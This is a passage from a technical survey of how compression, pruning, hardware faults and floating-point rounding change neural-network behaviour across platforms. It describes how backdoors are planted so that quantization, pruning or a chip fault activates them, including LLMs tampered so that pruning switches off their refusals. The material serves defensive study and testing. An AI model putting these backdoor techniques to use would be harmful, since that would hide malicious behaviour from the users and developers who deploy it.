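| VGG16 | Tampered | 82.5% | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | Honest | 92.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | Tampered | 92.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A user who tested the 8-bit copy would notice this immediately, but more selective versions are harder to spot. In one ResNet-18, rounding to 8 bits reduced accuracy on a chosen class from 98.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 92%. Hong and colleagues also built backdoors that respond to their trigger only after quantization.

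Random changes to the weights did not have this effect. When the researchers added noise of a similar size to 40 clean networks, quantization lowered their accuracy by at most 13%. An attacker therefore has to prepare the weights carefully. In the linear classifier, even the worst possible preparation would shift the score by only about 0.2 at 8 bits. Every weight would have to lie halfway between two permitted values, and every rounding error would have to push the score the same way. Rounding can do much more damage in a deep network because later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones.

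Using a different quantization method did not reliably help. One tampered network could defeat several methods, including some designed to handle unusually large weights, though a method that accounts for the curvature of the loss offered some protection. Retraining the whole network removed the hidden behaviour, but retraining only the last layer did not. Hong and colleagues think that the attack moves the weights to an unstable region, where small changes have large effects, and that retraining moves them out.

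### How much compression is safe?

If the trouble is a fragile point, it should be possible to calculate how much compression an answer can withstand. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove such a limit. Let γ be the margin, the lead of the correct class over its closest rival on a given input. Let L be the fastest rate at which the scores for that input can change as the weights change, and let ‖Δθ‖ be the size of the change in the weights (the square root of the summed squared changes). A change can alter the answer only if

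γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, compression cannot activate a backdoor on that input, however cleverly the attacker prepared the weights.

For the linear classifier, the margin is the distance of the score from zero, and the factor √2 is unnecessary. L is then the length of the input, √(1,000/3), or about 18.3. Rounding to 8 bits typically changes the weights by a total of about 0.0072, so it cannot change any answer whose score is more than 18.3 × 0.0072 ≈ 0.13 from zero. About 80% of ordinary inputs have scores that far from zero. At 4 bits the same calculation gives a threshold of 2.4, which guarantees the answer for almost no inputs, even though rounding typically shifts a score by only 0.08.

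The guarantee is so cautious because it assumes that all the rounding errors add up instead of cancelling out. This is far too pessimistic for a model from a trusted source, but a malicious supplier may have designed the model so that the errors do add up. The guarantee also applies to only one input at a time, so a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate the margin for inputs that contain it.

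Evans and Tanner also showed that low-rank compression can activate hidden backdoors. This compression replaces a table of weights with a simpler approximation that keeps the most important patterns and discards the rest. The answer flips if the discarded part contributed more than the whole margin in favour of the correct class.

### Models that change when someone prunes them

The same reasoning applies to pruning. Suppose that, on a harmful request, the weights pruning keeps add 5 to the score for complying and the weights it removes subtract 7. The full model scores −2 and refuses, but the pruned model scores 5 and complies.

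Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, built language models with this kind of hidden balance. They predicted which weights a user's pruning software would probably remove, trained harmful behaviour into weights likely to survive, and used some of the weights likely to be removed to cancel it. The prediction has to be good but needn't match the user's settings exactly, because different pruning methods rank weights similarly.

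The table shows how often tampered models gave a harmful answer to 300 harmful requests, as judged by another language model. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda chooses which weights to remove based on both their size and the usual size of their inputs. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

| Model | Before pruning | Magnitude, 20% removed | Wanda, 50% removed | SparseGPT, 50% removed |
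|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 95.7% | 93.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 36.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% | 94.3% | 80.7% | 89.3% |

Pruning also weakened the refusals of some honest models, but by much less. With the same pruning settings, the honest models gave harmful answers to between 2.7% and 22.0% of the requests. Before pruning, the tampered Llama model looked safer than the honest one, which gave harmful answers to 7.3% of the requests. The method also worked for other behaviours. A Qwen model that mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of its answers did so in 99.5% after Wanda removed half its weights.

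To check that the balance was responsible, Egashira and colleagues restored the weights that had been cancelling the harmful behaviour. After Wanda pruning, this reduced the harmful rate from 93.0% to 14.0% for Qwen and from 92.3% to 1.3% for Llama. A user could not do the same, because identifying those weights requires the model from before the tampering. When the researchers guessed which weights to restore using the tampered model alone, Qwen's rate fell only to 75.3%.

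SparseGPT gave users another option because it uses sample texts to adjust the weights that remain after pruning. When the samples were harmful requests with refusals, Qwen's harmful rate fell from 86.7% to 3.7%, and its performance on general benchmarks dropped by about three points. The same samples barely helped with Wanda, which doesn't adjust the remaining weights. Further training on refusals brought a pruned Qwen model's harmful rate close to zero after five steps, but training on ordinary instruction data did not. To use these remedies, the user must already suspect what kind of behaviour the attacker planted.

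The idea of nearby functions fits pruning less well than it fits graphics cards, because removing half of a model's weights is a large change. The full model need not be close to a decision boundary and may refuse by a wide margin, provided that pruning will remove the weights that produce that margin. The more a platform changes the computation, the less precise the attacker's preparation has to be. A hidden response that depends on a difference of 0.0000009 needs an almost perfect tie, but one that depends on pruning can use large contributions that cancel out.

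### Backdoors set off by a physical fault

In the cases so far, the chip works normally. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, instead used a deliberate hardware fault as the trigger. In small image networks, they planted backdoors that activate when an unusual value appears inside the computation. They ran the networks on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, and disturbed the chip at the right moment with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief change in supply voltage. If this produced the unusual value, the network gave the attacker's label.

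Many attempts missed. The table shows how often a disturbance produced the intended value.

| Images and place of the fault | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, copying the input | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Handwritten digits, first convolutional layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits, second convolutional layer | 17.8% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, second convolutional layer | 5.8% | 100.0% |

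Once the right value appeared, the backdoor worked every time. Even at a success rate of 5.8%, an attacker would need only about 17 attempts on average. But the attacker must also supply the model, get close to the device and practise on a chip of the same type.

The attack requires both the backdoored weights and the fault. The backdoored networks behaved normally without a fault, and the same single fault did not noticeably affect the accuracy of a clean network. In the hardware trojans of Clements and Lao, by contrast, the weights were clean and the chip was malicious.

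A chip under such an attack does not compute the network faithfully, so the case falls outside the definition of an algorithmic weakness. The platform supplies the trigger itself rather than selecting a nearby function. However, the learned response is still in the weights θ, so if engineers copied them to another chip, anything that produced the same internal value there would set off the backdoor.

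Looking for the trigger in the input is therefore a poor way to find these backdoors. Hommes and colleagues tried four standard detectors. In the digit networks, all four found a backdoor triggered by a pixel in the image, but only one found a backdoor triggered by a fault in the second convolutional layer. In the CIFAR-10 networks, three found the pixel-triggered backdoor and none found the fault-triggered one. When the researchers adapted one detector to cause the fault during its tests, it found the backdoor but also wrongly rejected nearly all clean images.

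Protecting the chip worked better. The team changed the code that copies the input so that it loads each value twice, masks the two copies with different random numbers and raises an alarm if they disagree. Of 500 electromagnetic pulses, 21.4% triggered the alarm and none activated the backdoor. An attacker who could cause matching faults in both copies might still evade the check. The backdoor also remains in the weights, so the defense helps only on devices that run the protected code.

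### Inputs that waste energy

An attacker may also want to drain a device's battery without changing its answers. On a spiking chip, the energy an input uses depends mainly on how many pulses it causes:

energy ≈ energy per operation × Σ (pulses a neuron sends × connections it feeds)

A neuron that feeds 100 others and fires three times causes 300 operations. Raptis and Stratigopoulos used the published figure for Intel's first Loihi chip, 23.6 picojoules per operation, to estimate how much energy their attacks consume. They tested one attack that tailors a pattern of extra and missing events to each input, and another that applies the same pattern to every input. The table shows how much each attack increased the number of operations, and how often the network's answer stayed the same.

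| Input | Tailored pattern | Same answer | Fixed pattern | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from an event camera | 1.50 times | 99.5% | 1.19 times | 91% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61 times | 99.9% | 1.24 times | 73% |
| Hand gestures from an event camera | 2.60 times | 98.5% | 1.09 times | 89% |

The tailored attack wastes more energy and is harder to notice, but the attacker has to run a long calculation on each input before the network receives it. The fixed pattern takes about a minute to prepare and could come from a constant light source in the camera's view or from altered sensor software. But it changes many of the network's answers, so users may notice something is wrong.

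It also wastes little energy in absolute terms. For the gesture network, the estimate is 808 microjoules per input. At one input per second, that is about 70 joules a day, or 7 watt-hours a year, less than a typical phone battery holds. The researchers did not measure the energy on a physical chip.

The number of pulses depends on the learned function and the input, but how much energy they use depends on the platform. A chip for ordinary dense networks performs almost the same number of multiplications for every input, so extra activity makes little difference unless the chip saves energy by skipping zeros. Language models are an exception because longer texts require more computation on any chip, so attacks that exploit text length should persist when the model moves to another platform. Raptis and Stratigopoulos cite an earlier attack that increased the energy use and delay of language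 software about thirtyfold, partly by exploiting the length of the text it had to process.

Two platforms can compute exactly the same function for a spiking network while only one is vulnerable, because the attack doesn't need to cause a wrong answer or exploit a nearby decision boundary. Running the network on hardware that uses the same amount of energy for every input would stop the attack, but would lose the energy savings that make spiking chips attractive.

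## Which defences carry over to a new platform?

Whether a defence carries over to a new platform depends mostly on where it acts. Hardware that uses the same energy for every input protects a spiking network only while the network runs on that hardware, but some other defences move with the model.

| Where the defence acts | Example | What a new platform should do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Adversarial training | Little if engineers copy the weights, possibly a lot if they retrain |
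| Input handling | JPEG compression before the network | Nothing if the product runs the same code |
| Arithmetic | Coarse rounding, or the noise of an analogue chip | Change or remove it |
| Proof | Robustness certificate | Invalidate it, unless the proof covers the new arithmetic |

The evidence mostly agrees with the table. Adversarial training survives rounding to 4 bits, but further training on ordinary images removes it almost completely.

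### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, as ordinary training does, but measures the loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here E is the average over the training examples. The training program cannot find the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so it usually approximates that maximum with a few steps of PGD. It then updates the weights using the altered examples and repeats the attack on the updated network in the next round.

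For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be calculated exactly. The earlier example had one strong input and 1,000 weak ones that average +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the class. A weight of w on a weak input adds 0.1w on average to the score for the correct class, but an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 can subtract 0.2w. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights on the weak inputs to zero, leaving the classifier that uses only the strong input, which lost little accuracy under attack.

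Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and takes longer than ordinary training. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) puts the extra time at about seven times that of ordinary training when each update uses seven steps of PGD.

### What quantization does to the benefit

Li's team also tested whether the benefit remains after quantization. They attacked a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under attack. The precision applies to both weights and activations.

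| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then rounded | 92.2% / 0.0% | 92.0% / 0.0% | 87.9% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, then rounded | 77.1% / 46.4% | 77.0% / 46.6% | 76.2% / 47.8% |
| Adversarial training, then further training on clean images | 90.9% / 0.0% | 90.5% / 0.0% | 89.0% / 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then further training on attacked images | 77.5% / 46.3% | 77.4% / 47.4% | 76.2% / 48.5% |

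Rounding alone did almost no harm to the robust network. Further training on clean images destroyed its robustness even at 32 bits, so the retraining was responsible. Engineers could easily make this mistake, because they often use quantization-aware training to recover accuracy lost to rounding. Here it would look very successful, because clean accuracy rises by about 13 points, even though the defence disappears.

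The slight rise in robustness at 4 bits may not be real. Li and colleagues write that robustness falls as precision falls, which contradicts their own figures. Rounding activations can also give PGD inaccurate gradients, which weakens the attack and makes the network look more robust than it is.

If engineers have to retrain, they can avoid the computation that adversarial training requires by starting from robust weights and training the quantized network to imitate a robust one. An 8-bit network trained this way on only 1% of the training data reached 45.7% accuracy under attack.

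Other work partly conflicts with Li's results. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) reports that adversarially trained networks lose accuracy faster than others as the precision of their weights drops, whereas in Li's experiment the robust network lost 0.9 points of clean accuracy at 4 bits and the ordinary one lost 4.2. The rounding method could explain the difference. Li's team used one that places more of the permitted values where most of the numbers lie, and the 2021 paper reports that a careful choice of quantization restores much of the robustness. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives results closer to Li's. Rounding the values between layers of robust networks changed their accuracy under transferred attacks by at most about half a point.

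### What pruning does to it

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, removed the smallest weights from a small, adversarially trained network for recognising handwritten digits and then retrained it. Its accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3 was 91.2% before pruning and 89.6% with 80% of the weights removed. Recognising digits is an easy task, so the network probably had more weights than it needed.

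The same network lost accuracy when Dangarikar and Merkel simulated chip damage by fixing some weights at zero. With 40% of the weights stuck, clean accuracy in the unpruned network fell from 98% to an average of 70%, while networks with ordinary training tolerated more stuck weights. The standard deviation across five runs was 31 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Pruning that removes whole neurons or filters is riskier. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. A layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Suppose it stretches each of 100 directions by a factor of 1, so the squares of the factors add up to 100. If training concentrates the same total equally in four directions, to make the rest easy to remove, each of the four has a factor of 5, and an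 attacker's change to the input along one of them changes the layer's output five times as much as before.

In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, networks that were easier to compress in this way were less robust. Adversarial training made them all more robust but did not remove the difference. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 that had been made easy to prune never matched the robustness of an ordinary robust network left unpruned, although it held up better once many filters had been removed from both. Fine-tuning after pruning also weakened the networks, with accuracy under attack falling much faster than clean accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues suggest combining moderate pruning with quantization or distillation.

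### Robust models make good surrogates

An attacker can use adversarial training too. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. For the main test, they altered 2,000 ImageNet pictures to fool four small surrogate models of each kind, then tested the altered pictures on eight larger target models of each kind. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

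| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The robust surrogate does better in both columns, by 35 points against robust targets and by 6 against ordinary ones. The two columns are hard to compare with each other because adversarially trained networks usually start with lower clean accuracy.

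The linear example suggests why. Adversarial training removes the weak inputs, on which two networks could differ, and leaves every network relying on the strong one, so the same attack works best against all of them. Awad and colleagues likewise suspect that adversarial training gives different models similar robust features.

Their budget of 16/255 was large. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes this large can spoil a picture for any model, whether or not the models share a weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore used 4/255 as their main test and counted only inputs that every system had handled correctly before the attack. Attacks still transferred among robust models, including some with different designs, but transfer could be weak between an ordinary and a robust network of the same design. They also found shared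 weaknesses among robust image encoders for vision-language models.

Adversarial training is still useful. A transferred attack cannot do more damage than the best direct attack with the same budget, so a network that keeps 46% accuracy under that direct attack keeps at least 46% under a transferred one. But the owner loses the extra protection of keeping the weights secret, because an attacker who can't reach them can download a public robust model and use it to build the attack. Switching at random between several robust models may also add little protection.

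### Defences around the network

Input-handling defences try to clean an image before the network receives it. They may blur it, compress it as a JPEG, or pass it through a diffusion model, a generative network that can remove noise. The cleaning code is separate from the network's weights θ, so engineers who copy only the weights to a new device lose the defence.

Replacing one input-cleaning defence with another during a move to new hardware would probably not stop an attacker who had prepared for the first. Wang and colleagues built attacks on one diffusion-based cleaner, averaging over its randomness, and tried them on eight other cleaning methods. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker had an advantage, however, because all the cleaners fed the same classifier, which the attacker knew.

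JPEG compression has a similar problem. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that attacks which take the compression into account lower the accuracy of leading adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-100 further than the same attacks without it. The difference was smaller than for ordinary networks.

Defences that rely on a platform's arithmetic are the least portable. Those that use a chip's noise don't transfer to other chips, and coarse rounding often hides the gradient without removing the weakness. Rounding inside a network can also make the weakness worse. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes how a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers. If each of 20 layers enlarges it by a fifth, it ends up about 38 times as large. Rounding is then more likely to push values to the next step than to erase the change. The paper limits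 this growth by adding a term to the training objective, so the protection depends on the weights. TriQDef, the defence against patches, also depends on the weights, because it trains versions of a network to differ at different precisions.

### What a certificate proves

A robustness certificate replaces testing with a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer for a particular input. The simplest method tracks the range of every number in the network. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the budget is 0.1, and the network computes

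h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), score = h₂ − h₁

with a positive score meaning "person". The calculation goes as follows:

1. Under attack, x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. So h₁ is between 0 and 0.4, and h₂ is between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the answer stays "person".

The true minimum is 0.6, because h₁ cannot be at its largest when h₂ is at its smallest. With a budget of 0.2, the same steps give a lower bound of 0, which is too low to certify the prediction, even though the score never falls below 0.4. Verifiers, the programs that produce such proofs, can avoid this by solving an exact optimisation problem, but that takes much longer.

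A certificate still holds on a new platform if the proven lead of the right class is more than 2δ, where δ is, as before, the largest change the platform makes to any score. Verifiers normally check only that the lead is positive.

### When the machine rounds

Suppose the computer with three significant digits from the earlier example calculates a score by adding ten terms of 0.004, plus 1, minus 1. The exact score is 0.04, so a proof in exact arithmetic gives the label "person". If the computer starts with the 1, every addition of 0.004 rounds back to 1.00 and the final score is 0, which is not positive.

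*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point error can invalidate the guarantees of real verifiers. Jia and Rinard darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove it safe, found the allowed perturbation that left the correct class with the smallest lead, and tried tiny random changes around it. They repeated this for 64 images and five implementations of the same network on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. The fastest and least accurate method of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82. A more cautious verifier did not certify any of the darkened images of digits, so this attack did not work against it, but it failed on a network that Jia and Rinard built to defeat it.

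In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found wrong certifications without darkening the images. They found adversarial examples for 9,671 test images on an ordinarily trained digit-recognition network, and a verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of those images. However, they measured the size of each adversarial change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can round it down. When they bounded the size rigorously, the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers fell from about 50% to about 5%, and its highest rate on trained linear classifiers fell from 23% to 0.16%. They did not repeat the stricter test on neural networks.

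For a network built in good faith, these failures undermine the proof more than they endanger users. Some of the rounding errors that Jin and colleagues exploited were in the thirteenth decimal place, and an attacker who can exceed the certified budget by that much doesn't need to exploit a rounding error.

A dishonest supplier can do more damage. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, altered a digit network so that its behaviour depended on the precision or on the order in which the machine adds numbers. One version was right on 98.11% of test images with 64-bit numbers and on 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another reacted to the order of addition, which varied with the software library, the processor and even the number of images processed together:

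| Images processed together | PyTorch, processor | PyTorch, graphics card | Flux, processor | Flux, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

All eight verifiers caught this second network, but none detected the hidden behaviour in the network that reacted to precision or in a third that reacted to rarer orders of addition. The third network did not misbehave in any of the eight set-ups tested, so its danger is still theoretical.

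Some of these verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations, but the example of the three-digit computer shows why that may not be enough. A verifier that adds the ten small terms first does not need to round and reports a score of exactly 0.04. Its range is correct for the exact sum and for its own order of addition, but it does not include the 0 that another machine computes.

### Repairs and what they cost

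The simplest fix is to prove safety for slightly larger perturbations than necessary. Jia and Rinard reject this, as do Jin and colleagues, because no fixed margin is always enough. Jin and colleagues built a linear model with very large inputs in which the error in the certified distance reached about 1,000.

| Repair | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic in the verifier | A network that the product also computes exactly | Probably too slow, and common libraries do not compute networks exactly |
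| Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up | The order of operations and precision that the verifier models | Wider ranges, and a new analysis for each faster algorithm or lower precision |
| Restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid | Any platform whose error stays below a set limit | A restricted network, with less known about how to train it to be robust |

Rounding the bounds outwards reduced the success of Jin's attack on random linear classifiers to zero. Szász and colleagues add that this defence is reliable for a deployed network if the machine always performs operations in the same order and the verifier uses that order too. Engineers would then have to give up some of the reordering of sums that makes graphics cards fast. Szász and colleagues offer no general solution for machines whose order varies.

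The grid works because it limits the possible right answers. If every activation and every weight is a multiple of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256, or about 0.004. A machine whose error is less than half of that can recover the exact answer by rounding its result to the nearest multiple. The two graphics cards in the previous section differed by 0.0000009, far below the limit. Quantization is a poor defence on its own, but it can make a proof hold across platforms. The verifier has to be run on the quantized network, because a certificate for the original weights covers a different function.

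### Testing the model that ships

Few deployed networks have certificates, so most developers have to rely on tests. Average accuracy on clean inputs is a poor guide. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), conversion to 8 bits lowered the accuracy of a Wide ResNet-50 by only 1% to 2%, while a measure of how well its scores separated the classes fell by 8%. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights lowered the accuracy of a group of image networks by less than one point on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but lowered the accuracy of one of them by more than four points on sketches.

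The evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

1. Run the compiled, compressed model on the product's own chip, with the same library, input handling and number of inputs processed together. Each of these can change the result.
2. Attack it in ways that do not depend on its true gradient, such as Boundary, GeoDA or a straight-through estimator. ZOO and Square alone are not enough, because rounding can hamper both.
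3. Attack it from surrogates as well: the full-precision original, a separately trained copy and, if the product uses adversarial training, a public robust model.
4. Count an input as robust only if the model survives every attack on it.
5. Compare outputs with the original model and across devices, input by input, on clean, attacked and unusual inputs. Record the largest difference in scores as a rough lower estimate of δ.
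6. Repeat the tests after any further training, pruning or change of compiler. Run backdoor detectors on a floating-point copy too, since 8-bit arithmetic can blind them.

*AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that interpret electrical signals from the brain. A direct attack reduced one 8-bit network's accuracy to 22.57%, and an attack transferred from the full-precision version reduced it to 22.78%. This suggests that rounding was not hiding the gradient, because the transferred attack should then have done clearly more damage than the direct one. The simulated 8-bit network and the one running on an Nvidia Jetson board had almost the same accuracy on clean inputs, 59.22% and 58.99%, but only an input-by-input comparison revealed that they gave different answers on about one clean input in 40.

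Comparing two devices on a limited number of inputs can miss rare disagreements. If the devices agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, they could still disagree on about one in 1,000 inputs overall. Random inputs are unlikely to include one that an attacker has prepared, so a tester should also use DIVA or a similar method to search for disagreements.
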